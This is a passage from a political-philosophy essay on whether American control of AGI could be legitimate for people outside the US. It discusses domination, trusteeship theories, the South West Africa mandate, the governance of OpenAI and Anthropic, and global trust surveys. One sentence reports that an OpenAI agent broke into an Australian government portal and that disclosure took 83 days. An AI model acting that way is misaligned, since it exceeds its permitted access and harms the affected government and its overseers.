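| Option | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| American control | 80 | 20 |
| Allied coalition | 75 | 15 |
| Joint pause | 60 | Not feasible |
| Several rival projects | 50 | 10 |
| Chinese control | 30 | 5 |

American control ranks first in both cases, so the second premise makes it legitimate in both. But in case B it leaves most outsiders close to destitution. They would have reason to prefer it to the other options, as a hostage has reason to prefer the gentler of two kidnappers, but this preference gives nobody a right to rule them. If a joint pause then became feasible in case B, with the same score of 60, American control would lose its legitimacy even though its treatment of people had not changed.

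A defender could revise the premise to require that a power also meet some decent minimum, such as a score of 50. American control would then be legitimate in case A but not in case B. The revision is a clear improvement, but it still makes legitimacy depend entirely on how well people live.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a republican philosopher, objects to that dependence with the example of a slave who has a kindly master. The master never beats him and lets him live more or less as he likes, so the slave may live better than many free labourers. But the master could change his mind at any time, and nobody would stop him. The slave therefore has to watch his master's moods and stay in favour. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the power to interfere at will is itself domination.

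Ghana would be in a similar position if it depended on an American AGI project for medicines and energy and the project could cut off supplies at will. Its government would hesitate to criticise Washington at the United Nations, even if no American official had made a threat. The comparison with slavery has limits, since a donor does not own the people it helps and Ghana could sometimes find another supplier. It fits best where the project could also disarm Ghana or stop anyone else from helping.

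People object to unchosen rule even when the ruler behaves well. The political philosopher John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour by force and then governs it justly. Most people think the annexation is still wrong. A defender of good results can answer that people may be reacting to the injustices that real annexing states nearly always commit. Anna Stilz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out alongside Simmons's, replies that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities, and that well-meaning strangers can fail to meet this interest even if they govern fairly.

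Some critics think Pettit asks for the impossible. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that in any society, whatever its laws, enough members acting together could overpower any individual. Weak countries have also always lived beside strong ones. If some domination is unavoidable, all anyone can do is reduce it, and a benevolent American project might leave outsiders less dominated than any other arrangement.

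This reply is plausible, and it means outsiders cannot reject American control just because it involves some domination. But the second premise still fails. If the degree of domination matters, two projects that deliver identical results can differ in legitimacy because one publishes its rules and lets outsiders challenge them while the other does neither. A project that could easily reduce its power over outsiders but chooses not to would need to justify that choice, even if everyone were prospering.

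Good results can still justify particular actions. If an AGI project could stop a pandemic only by acting before consulting anyone, it should probably act. But a justification for one action is different from a general right to rule, which the hegemon argument requires.

### What would bind the next administration?

A Kenyan who relies on the third premise has to trust people who have not yet taken office. American foreign aid shows how quickly a new administration can change policy. The US Agency for International Development had run aid programmes since 1961. The administration that took office in January 2025 froze most aid at once, announced by March that it was cancelling 83 per cent of the agency's programmes, and closed the agency in July. Patients in Kenya and elsewhere had relied on clinics that the agency funded, but they had no vote in the election that brought this administration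 to power.

Access to AI can disappear even faster, as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 showed. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's essay on a coalition of democracies to 11 June. The order came the next day and made no exception for the democracies he hoped would join.

A promise in American law would give outsiders limited protection. Congress can repeal a statute, and within American law it can override a treaty by passing a later statute. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. People abroad may therefore find it hard to challenge a broken promise in an American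 court.

Ikenberry would expect the United States to keep many of its promises anyway, because a leader that breaks them loses its partners' cooperation. That gives other countries a good reason to trust it, but only while American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines and foreign customers.

The project could also write its promises into the AGI's model specification, so that the system would refuse an order to cut off Kenyan hospitals. But whoever can retrain the system can remove the instruction, and making it permanent would prevent people from correcting mistakes. The project could make a firmer commitment by handing over something hard to take back, such as a copy of the model running in data centres that other governments control. This would give outsiders some protection against a broken promise, but it might make everyone less safe by making theft and misuse more likely. Without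 such a handover, outsiders would need the project to have duties that somebody else could enforce.

### A standard between results and democracy

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a less demanding test than global democracy in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). They were thinking of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They doubted that the conditions for democracy exist at the global level, but they also thought that the consent of states was not enough, since weak states often cannot afford to refuse and many governments do not represent their people. Their standard asks for the continuing consent of democratic states, together with three qualities:

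1. Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the most basic human rights.
2. Comparative benefit: it provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
3. Institutional integrity: its conduct roughly matches its own stated procedures and goals.

People outside an institution need reliable information to judge these things. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to be open enough for independent groups to check its claims and challenge the terms on which it is accountable.

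The benevolent hegemon argument addresses only comparative benefit, leaving out integrity, consent and information. The companies that signed the September accord have promised independent audits, and their conduct after the first deadlines will show whether they meant it. No foreign democracy has consented to American companies or officials making these decisions for its people. The lack of information is the clearest failure, because the administration will not publish its framework for testing frontier models or the list of partners who get early access.

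Buchanan and Keohane designed their test for institutions with limited powers. A board with a decisive advantage would have far more power than the World Trade Organization, so a minimal standard seems too low for it. The test is more useful for judging the arrangements of December 2026, because it identifies defects that the United States could fix without giving any foreigner a vote, and publishing the framework would be one of the easiest fixes.

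## Holding AGI in trust for humanity

A trustee controls something but has to use it for other people's benefit. Suppose parents leave money to a young child, and her uncle manages it until she grows up. He decides how to invest it, and she has no say. But if he spends it on himself, someone can sue him on her behalf, and a court can replace him and make him repay the money. If Americans held AGI on similar terms, non-Americans would have some protection that did not depend on American goodwill, even without a vote.

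Politicians and companies often use the word "trust" more loosely. The uncle's position has five features that a real trust over AGI would also need:

1. Named beneficiaries: it is clear whom the trustee serves.
2. Loyalty: the trustee acts for the beneficiaries, even when this conflicts with his own interests.
3. A duty to account: he has to tell them what he has done and why.
4. Standing: the beneficiaries, or someone acting for them, can take a breach to a court or another independent body.
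5. Removal: somebody else can replace him.

Standing matters most in practice, because a court cannot punish or remove a trustee if nobody is able to bring a case.

### States as trustees

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti argues in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that states hold their power partly in trust for people in other countries. He writes that a state used to resemble a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but is now more like a small flat in a crowded tower block that nobody can leave.

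Benvenisti gives three grounds for this view in his *AJIL Symposium* summary (2013). People cannot control their lives if foreign governments shape their opportunities without hearing them. Everyone has equal moral worth, so governments owe foreigners a reason for treating them differently from citizens. And because the earth belongs to everyone, a state that keeps part of it for itself has to explain why.

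The duties he derives from this are deliberately minimal. A state must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy, give the people it affects a voice, and accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so. It may have to accept some loss in a catastrophe. But it can still put its own citizens first, and he does not ask it to give foreigners votes.

Suppose US officials are deciding whether to let a company train a system that it may be unable to control. On Benvenisti's account, they have to consider how the risk would affect Indonesians, let Indonesians make their case, and adopt any safeguard that would protect them without disadvantaging Americans. The officials could not excuse themselves by pointing out that China ignores Indonesians too, because these duties do not depend on reciprocity, although he allows that a lack of it may affect the decision. They could still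 approve the training after doing all this.

Trusteeship has an ugly history. European powers claimed to be improving Africans' well-being when they divided the continent in the 1880s, and the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Benvenisti cites in support of duties to humankind, also defended colonial settlement. Benvenisti replies that his version limits powerful states and gives them no new right to intervene. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he adds that English judges were already using the idea of a trust to limit officeholders' power in the early seventeenth century. He prefers "trusteeship" to gentler words such as "stewardship" because its history is a warning about abuse. He writes that people should not trust their trustees, and that trustees have to prove they are serving the beneficiaries.

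In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing what people owe to later generations. Benvenisti argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, in an essay summarised in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026). But the opinion was about greenhouse gases, and the court's advisory opinions do not bind states.

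His theory does well on beneficiaries and the duty to account. It is weaker on loyalty, since a family trustee could not put his own children first unless the terms of the trust allowed it. He mostly leaves standing for later work, suggesting that national or international courts might review whether states comply, but nobody could remove the United States as trustee.

### Acting in other people's name

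Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent developed a stricter theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, holds power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2018) restates the theory's two central principles. First, no party may dictate terms to another of equal standing. Second, a public action is legitimate only if people can understand it as done in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to it.

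Health warnings on cigarette packets limit free expression, but a government can plausibly impose them on behalf of the people they restrict, whereas it cannot torture someone on that person's behalf. The principle also protects foreigners. A state that detains a terrorism suspect abroad owes him humane treatment and due process, because otherwise it could not claim any authority to hold him.

Criddle and Fox-Decent would extend protection to people *subject* to a power, while Benvenisti would extend it to everyone a decision might *affect*. Their theory therefore offers less to a garment worker in Dhaka who loses her wage to AGI. But it places stricter demands on whoever holds a decisive advantage, because it condemns domination as well as abuse. Under their theory, an American project that could disarm Nigeria at will would need to put that power under law, even if it treated Nigeria well.

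Both theories face the objection that the trustee may judge its own conduct. US officials could consider Indonesia's interests carefully, or convince themselves that they were running a dangerous experiment on everyone's behalf, and nobody could correct them if they were wrong. Criddle and Fox-Decent partly answer this objection, since they expect states that disagree to negotiate in good faith and, if necessary, go to an impartial third party. They also endorse work by Chimène Keitner showing that states feel obliged to justify their use of force to other states. Her examples include Iraq in 2003 and Crimea in 2014, where the invading governments gave reasons but did not wait for anyone to accept them.

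A third party can help only if the trustee agrees to appear before it. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued over American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Other states can now sue the United States there only under particular treaties or with its agreement.

### The mandate for South West Africa

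The mandates that followed the First World War show what can happen to a trust without a dependable enforcer. The victors took territories from Germany and the Ottoman Empire and agreed to govern them under League of Nations supervision. The League's Covenant called the inhabitants' well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia.

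On paper, this arrangement had much of what a trust needs. The mandate named the inhabitants as beneficiaries, and South Africa had to promote their well-being and report on its work every year. A commission of independent experts advised the League's Council, but the Council decided by unanimous vote, according to a legal commentary by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states. South Africa had a vote when the Council discussed its mandate, so it could block a decision against itself. The inhabitants could send petitions, but only through the South African authorities.

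The League dissolved in 1946. South Africa refused to put the territory under the new United Nations trusteeship system and extended apartheid there. In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, two former League members, took South Africa to the International Court of Justice. According to the law review note *The South West Africa Cases*, they argued that apartheid violated both the mandate and the Covenant.

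The court accepted jurisdiction in 1962 and spent most of 1965 hearing evidence and argument. On 18 July 1966 the judges split seven to seven. The president's casting vote decided that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the matter, according to the International Court of Justice's *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*. So the court never ruled on whether apartheid had breached the trust.

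In the International Court of Justice's *South West Africa Cases* (1966), the majority reasoned that South Africa had owed its duties concerning the inhabitants to the League of Nations as an institution. Individual members could sue only over a few special interests of their own, such as their missionaries' freedom to work in the territory, and the inhabitants' welfare was not one of these. The majority accepted that the "sacred trust" was a moral ideal, but held that a moral ideal creates legal rights only when it is put into legal form. The League, the only body that could have held South Africa to account, had dissolved in 1946.

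*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Forster* (1966) takes the opposite view, that the essence of the mandate required the court to examine the complaints and say whether they were justified. Forster's position is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a trust, but the majority exposed a defect in the mandate. The states that wrote it had described South Africa's duties in detail without ensuring that someone could always enforce them.

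Removing South Africa took much longer than the lawsuit. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in October 1966, and in 1971 the court advised that South Africa's presence in the territory was illegal. South Africa stayed anyway, and Namibia became independent only in 1990, after a long guerrilla war and years of diplomatic pressure.

The rules on standing have since loosened. In 2022 the court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. The alleged crimes had not injured The Gambia, but every party to that treaty has an interest in seeing the others obey it. States could write a treaty on AGI with the same effect, but a vague statement that a power acts for humanity would probably not be enough to give other states standing.

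### Truman's sacred trust

On 27 October 1945 President Truman used the same phrase about the atomic bomb. Time magazine reported that he told a crowd in New York's Central Park that Americans regarded their possession of it as "a sacred trust". He said that, because of their love of peace, the world knew they would not violate this trust. In a radio address that August, reproduced on the history website Bunk, he had said, "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force". He said Britain, Canada and the United States would keep the secret of the bomb until someone found a way to control the weapon.

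Truman's trust had beneficiaries, in a loose sense, and a promise of loyalty. But the United States had appointed itself trustee, it did not have to explain its actions to other countries, and no foreign government could enforce the promise. Even the two other countries that shared the secret had little protection. In 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that stopped most sharing of nuclear information, including with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up its wartime veto over the bomb's use.

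A defender could answer that the trust worked, because the United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not use the bomb again, though it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. That is good evidence of Truman's restraint, but it shows little about what would have constrained a different president.

From 1947, the United States governed the Marshall Islands under a UN trusteeship while testing nuclear weapons there. After fallout from a 1954 test reached inhabited islands, the islanders petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council to stop the tests. The council urged precautions but did not call for a halt, and testing continued until 1958. The islanders were named beneficiaries of the trust and had a formal way to complain, which most non-Americans now lack with AGI, but no independent body could stop the United States.

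### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to work for humanity, and both have unusual legal structures meant to support that claim. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Since a restructuring in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, and the trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company.

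Both businesses are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation | The Trust can choose a majority; stockholders choose the rest |
| Who chooses the people above them | The Foundation's board elects its own members | The trustees elect their successors |
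| Who can enforce the public purpose | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, against the Foundation; large stockholders, against the company's directors | The company and certain long-standing stockholders, against the Trust; large stockholders, against the company's directors |
| Who can change the arrangement | The Foundation and the company, subject to the attorneys general | Large supermajorities of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent |

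A person in Lagos does not appear in the table. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation also owe no duty to someone merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owns enough of OpenAI to sue its directors, so some non-Americans do have standing, but they have it as investors. A Nigerian whom OpenAI had injured might sue for her own loss, but she would not be enforcing the company's duty to humanity.

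The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the closest thing OpenAI's Foundation has to an independent enforcer. Charities often serve too many people to name, so American states let a public official enforce a charity's purposes. Before OpenAI restructured, the two attorneys general obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can also block a model's release. These constraints are real, but the attorneys general answer to voters in their own states, so a Texan has no more control over them than a Nigerian does. They also have many other duties, and they may not want to damage an important local employer for the sake of people abroad.

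Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, which helps with loyalty. However, the Trust is a "purpose trust", which means it serves a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries with rights of their own. Investors have the clearest power to enforce or change it, and their profits may conflict with the long-term benefit of humanity.

Boards may also find it hard to remove an executive even when they have the legal power. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The new structure preserves the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors, but it leaves OpenAI just as dependent on its staff and investors.

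The duty to account looks weak too. A public benefit corporation has to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government portal. A trustee who took that long to tell a beneficiary about an intrusion into her property would have to justify the delay.

### Can a company represent humanity?

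Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, distinguish "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy". Democratic agents make decisions for others because those people, or a body they elected, have authorised them to. Agents of democracy strengthen democratic values such as openness and accountability, which a company can do without authorisation, for example by publishing its safety tests.

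Erman and Furendal argue that AI companies get their influence from their expertise and market position, neither of which gives them authority to decide for others. A company that faithfully passed on people's concerns would still lack this authority. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an investor born in Nigeria, joined OpenAI's board in January 2025. He may understand what Nigerians need better than the other directors, but no Nigerian institution chose him.

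This is a good argument against calling such companies democratic, but it does not rule out trusteeship. The child's uncle can be a proper trustee even though she did not choose him. But she needs a trustee because she is too young to manage the money, and the Covenant similarly described whole peoples as not yet able to stand by themselves. Adults in Lagos or Jakarta can judge their own interests, so a company or government that claims to be their trustee needs some other reason for deciding without them. Perhaps an emergency leaves no time to consult them, or no worldwide institution exists that could decide. Either reason would support a temporary trust more than a permanent one.

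Benvenisti quotes C.S. Lewis's warning that a tyranny sincerely exercised for its victims' good may be the most oppressive kind, and he worries that even generous global taxes would treat the poor as objects instead of agents. He therefore insists on a voice for foreigners as well as concern for their welfare.

### What would make it a trust

Erman and Furendal use the International Committee of the Red Cross as an example of a private body that gained authority from states, which gave it a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with the laws of war. They think moral or expert organisations could one day receive a similar role in AI governance, but that companies with market power probably will not. An outside body of this kind could supervise a company or government that held AGI in trust.

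The holder would owe outsiders a hearing. Before training a system above an agreed level of risk, it would publish a notice and give foreign governments and individuals perhaps 60 days to object. American agencies already take comments from foreigners on many proposed regulations, but there is no such procedure when a company decides to train a model.

The holder would then publish its reasons and answer the main objections. If Indonesia had argued that a test could disable its ports, citing benefits to humanity would not be an adequate answer. Some reasons would have to stay secret for security, and outside reviewers with clearance could examine those.

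The reviewers would need to be people the holder could not choose or dismiss. They could suspend a decision if the holder had refused a hearing or ignored a serious foreign interest. This would slow the project down, and a rival government might file objections to cause delay. Fixed deadlines would limit the delay, as would letting the holder act first in an emergency and face review afterwards. Reviewers without the power to suspend decisions would avoid this problem, but outsiders would then have no way to stop a decision they objected to. The Marshall Islanders were in that position in 1954, when they petitioned the UN to stop US nuclear tests in their islands and the tests continued.

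Anthropic could take a smaller step without waiting for a treaty. Certain stockholders can already enforce its trust, and the company could give the same power to an independent body representing people outside the United States. OpenAI could do something similar by contract. Neither change would give foreigners control of either company, but investors might object to the risk of lawsuits.

Loyalty to humanity would be harder for officials in a government project, because they have legal and political duties to put Americans first. A trust can serve several beneficiaries with competing interests if its terms specify how to rank them. For example, Congress could let officials favor Americans when distributing benefits but forbid them from imposing a serious risk of catastrophe on other countries without independent review.

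Removal is the hardest requirement to meet. Outsiders could gain a say in appointing or dismissing the people who run an AGI project, but nobody could dismiss the United States itself. A more realistic substitute is to require outside consent for particular powers, for instance by letting a foreign institution hold one of the keys needed to run the most dangerous systems. The project would have to accept this arrangement before it stopped needing other countries' chips, customers or cooperation. After that, a legal ruling might not be enough to constrain it. South Africa stayed in Namibia for 19 years after the International Court of Justice called its presence illegal, and it had nothing close to the decisive advantage that AGI could give the United States.

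## What people outside the United States say in surveys

A defender of American control could claim that outsiders don't need votes or an enforceable trust because they already accept American leadership in AI. Surveys can test whether outsiders do accept it, but the results are evidence of sociological legitimacy, not normative legitimacy. Pollsters also usually ask whom people trust, and trust is looser than belief in a right to rule.

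*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025) reports that only 22 per cent of Greeks trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. Low trust does not prove that a power is illegitimate. Hardly anyone would deny the Greek parliament's right to pass laws on AI, because Greeks elected it. But foreigners did not elect the US government, so anyone who says they have consented to American control of AI needs other evidence. If most French people distrust the United States in this role, the claim is false for France.

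High trust in the United States is not consent either. A survey respondent who trusts it has not authorised it to do anything, just as a patient may trust a surgeon without having agreed to an operation.

### Pew's 25-country survey

Poushter and his colleagues describe the best cross-national evidence, a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and asked 3,605 Americans the same questions in March. It asked how much people trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "none at all", or say they were not sure. The figures for trust combine "a lot" and "some".

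Across countries, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. More people distrusted than trusted the United States in 15 of the 24 countries outside it, though only narrowly in Argentina. The table gives percentages for 14 of them.

| Country | Trust US | Distrust US | Trust China | Trust EU | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
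| Nigeria | 79 | 11 | 79 | 72 | 46 |
| Israel | 70 | 22 | 22 | 54 | 72 |
| India | 64 | 17 | 27 | 44 | 89 |
| Kenya | 62 | 18 | 61 | 58 | 54 |
| South Korea | 58 | 26 | 21 | 53 | 55 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 33 | 64 | 58 | 74 |
| Japan | 41 | 32 | 7 | 43 | 41 |
| Britain | 37 | 48 | 24 | 56 | 57 |
| Brazil | 35 | 45 | 32 | 26 | 36 |
| Germany | 33 | 56 | 23 | 71 | 70 |
| Canada | 33 | 56 | 17 | 57 | 64 |
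| Australia | 30 | 67 | 15 | 59 | 65 |
| Mexico | 24 | 60 | 38 | 35 | 50 |
| France | 21 | 71 | 17 | 47 | 47 |

Most South Koreans trust the United States and most Australians don't, though both countries are allies that rely on it for their defence. Nigerians trust all three foreign powers more than their own government, so their 79 per cent trust in the United States is little evidence that they prefer American control.

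The medians can mislead because they count Greece and India equally, whereas cosmopolitans think every person should count equally. Weighting the 24 foreign countries by population gives roughly 53 per cent trust in the United States, 47 per cent in the EU and 35 per cent in China. Unlike the medians, this puts the United States ahead of the EU, but only because of India, which has nearly half of the combined population. Without India, the EU leads by about 50 per cent to 44. The Indian figure may be out of date, because Pew interviewed Indians before August 2025, when the United States imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods.

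### What the answers mean

Many respondents knew very little about AI. In Kenya, 49 per cent had heard or read nothing about it, but 80 per cent gave an opinion on whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. At least 29 per cent of Kenyans must therefore have given an opinion without having heard or read anything about AI. They may have been judging the United States in general.

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that people who liked the United States tended to trust it more to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people who liked the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12 per cent of those who disliked it. Trust in the United States was also higher on the Australian right (53 per cent) than on the left (15 per cent), and supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe were generally more trusting than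 other Europeans. Turkey was the exception, with more trust on the left. Age also made a difference in some countries, such as Nigeria, where 82 per cent of adults under 35 trusted the United States, compared with 65 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Young adults were also more likely to trust China in 19 countries, so their answers may reflect greater trust in foreign powers in general.

The wording of the question also matters. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, covers a survey in which only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. When Pew asked Americans whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, 44 per cent said they did. The surveys also differed in method and date, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

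The bigger difficulty for outsiders is that "effectively" doesn't specify whose interests the regulation serves. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models could count as effective regulation if its purpose was to keep those models out of foreign hands. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who responded to the order with a post that ended "America First. Always." A Canadian who trusted American officials to regulate AI competently could still have found that their regulation worked against her interests.

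Pew also did not ask whether the United States had any right to regulate AI for the rest of the world. An Indian may think that American officials regulate AI well but have no right to do so in India. Eighty-nine per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, which may suggest that many prefer Indian regulation to American, but Pew did not ask them to choose between the two.

### The United States or China?

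In 17 of the 24 foreign countries in the 2025 survey, more people trusted the United States than China to regulate AI. More people trusted China in six, including Indonesia and Mexico, and the two were tied in Nigeria. Some of these gaps were only one or two percentage points, too small to mean much.

China did better in the next edition. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) draws on interviews with 13,696 adults in 12 other places between 8 February and 13 May 2026. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China most. The United States came first only in the Philippines, which is its treaty ally. People in Ghana, Peru and Colombia trusted China and the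 United States about equally.

Pew asked in a different set of countries this time, most of them middle-income, where people tend to see China more favourably, so China's figures of 27 per cent one year and 43 per cent the next cannot be read as a rise. The new results do show that the 2025 ranking, with the EU first and China last, does not hold worldwide. In Chile and Thailand people trusted all three at about the same rate, so a defender of American control could not say that they had chosen the United States over the other two.

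Even a clear preference for the United States over China would be weak evidence that people accept US control of AGI, because Pew's questions about trust did not cover an allied coalition or a joint pause.

### Building it, using it and sharing control

People may think a country is good at building AI without trusting it to regulate AI. In a poll published in June 2026, the London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including American allies such as Japan, Poland and Canada and large emerging economies such as India, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). In 11 of the 15, including Britain, Canada and France, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was (The Next Web, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). Believing that a country is ahead does not necessarily mean wanting it to lead. When Public First asked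 whose models people trusted, most favoured their own country's. Japan's came next, just ahead of those from the United States.

Only 19 per cent of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, while Pew found that a median of 48 per cent distrusted the United States as a regulator. The two figures are not directly comparable because the countries and questions differ, but it is plausible that many people like American products more than American authority.

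Public First also found that most people who distrusted American models used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. This doesn't necessarily mean that they accept American leadership. A Brazilian office worker may use ChatGPT because it is the best tool available or because her employer pays for it, without thinking that an American company should decide what AI does in Brazil. More than three-quarters of respondents wanted their data to stay in their own country, which suggests that they dislike at least one form of dependence.

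Pew finished its 2026 interviews a month before the June order made that dependence much more visible. A later poll for the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, covered more than 35,000 people in 34 countries between 21 July and 5 August 2026, but its questions were about world affairs in general. According to The Straits Times' *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions*, 39 per cent were comfortable with the United States taking a leading role, compared with 37 per cent for China, 52 per cent for the United Nations and 60 per cent for Canada, which ranked first.

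In the same poll, 57 per cent wanted countries to cooperate on global challenges even if their national interests suffered somewhat, and 61 per cent supported countries working together without either the United States or China. These results are encouraging for advocates of an international AGI project, but they don't show how many people would let an international body overrule their own government on AI. People often support cooperation in principle and then oppose a particular agreement once they learn what they would have to give up.

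High trust in the EU also doesn't show that people want international control. To Kenyans, for example, the EU is a foreign power, and they have no more say in its decisions than in those of the US.

### Trusting a president or trusting a country

Pew conducted both of its surveys on trust in AI regulation during Trump's second term, except for the first 12 days of interviews in 2025, so the surveys can't show how that trust changed when he took office. More general polls suggest it probably fell in several allied countries.

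Some of the best evidence comes from Australia, where the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, asks every year whether people trust various countries to act responsibly in the world. The institute's *Trust in global powers* shows that trust in the United States fell from 65 per cent in 2022 to 56 per cent in 2024, while Joe Biden was president, and then to 36 per cent in 2025, soon after Trump returned. Its *Global powers and world leaders* (2026) records a further fall of five points, which would leave trust at about 31 per cent. The largest drop came with the change of president, but the decline under Biden must have had other causes.

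Opinion elsewhere has also shifted from the United States towards China. Canadians strongly favoured the United States over China in 2023, rated the two equally in 2025, and now prefer China, according to The Standard's *China overtakes the United States in global favorability*. The same Pew poll found that people saw China more favourably than the United States in 25 of 36 places and the United States more favourably in only six, according to an Associated Press report carried by WRVO (2026). Pew conducted the interviews between February and May, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, so the results may partly reflect the war. In the second half of Biden's term, people generally had more confidence in him than in Xi Jinping, but Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports that more people now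 have confidence in Xi than in Trump.

Max Weber counted devotion to an exceptional leader as one kind of legitimacy, which he called charismatic. It belongs to the leader, so a successor does not automatically inherit it. The political scientist David Easton later distinguished specific support, which depends on what the current office-holders do, from diffuse support, which is attachment to the institution and can survive a bad government. An American who voted against Trump shows diffuse support if she accepts the rules by which he won and therefore still thinks the presidency has the right to make decisions.

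Outsiders' trust seems mostly specific, meaning that it depends on which government is in office. A Canadian who trusts American control of AI under one president but not the next has accepted the conduct of a particular government, and an election in which she cannot vote may replace that government. AGI decisions could last much longer than a presidency. The same applies to people who trust the United States now, such as supporters of Europe's populist right, many of whom might change their minds if a Democrat won in 2028. Americans' own trust is partisan too: 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their country to regulate AI in 2025, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and those who lean Democratic.

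Only 21 per cent of Australians have confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, about ten points fewer than trust the United States, so some Australians distinguish the country from its president. To measure acceptance of an institution, a pollster would have to survey the same people under several presidents, or ask whether they would accept American control regardless of who was president.

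### Who is missing

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) covers only high-income and middle-income countries. Neither of Pew's surveys on AI regulation includes people in poorer countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sudan and Afghanistan. Both surveys also leave out the Chinese, the largest national group of non-Americans after Indians. Any claim about what "the world" thinks of American control based on these surveys therefore excludes more than a billion people living in America's main rival.

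In the middle-income countries Pew surveyed in 2026, a median of 28 per cent had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 9 per cent in high-income countries. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) warns that opinion "may still be taking shape". In some middle-income countries, around four in ten people or more were unsure how AI would affect jobs, which is an easier question than who should control it. One way to deal with this is to use deliberative polls, which give people information and time for discussion before asking for their views.

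The gap is even wider for AGI. In 2025, Pew described AI to respondents as technology that learns tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". A Nigerian who trusts the United States to regulate that kind of software might not trust it with a system that could replace most workers or disarm her country. To find out, a pollster would need to describe such a system, explain who would control it, and ask whether she would accept that arrangement if she could not vote the controllers out.

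## Representation without citizenship

Someone in Washington could represent Nigerians' interests even though no Nigerian had elected her. British politicians made a similar claim in 1765 about American colonists, who could not vote for members of Parliament.

### Virtual representation

In 1765 Parliament passed the Stamp Act, which taxed newspapers and legal documents in the American colonies. Both sides agreed that Parliament could tax British subjects only with the consent of their representatives, and the colonists elected none of its members. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who had helped draft the act, argued in *The Regulations Lately Made Concerning the Colonies* that they had representatives anyway.

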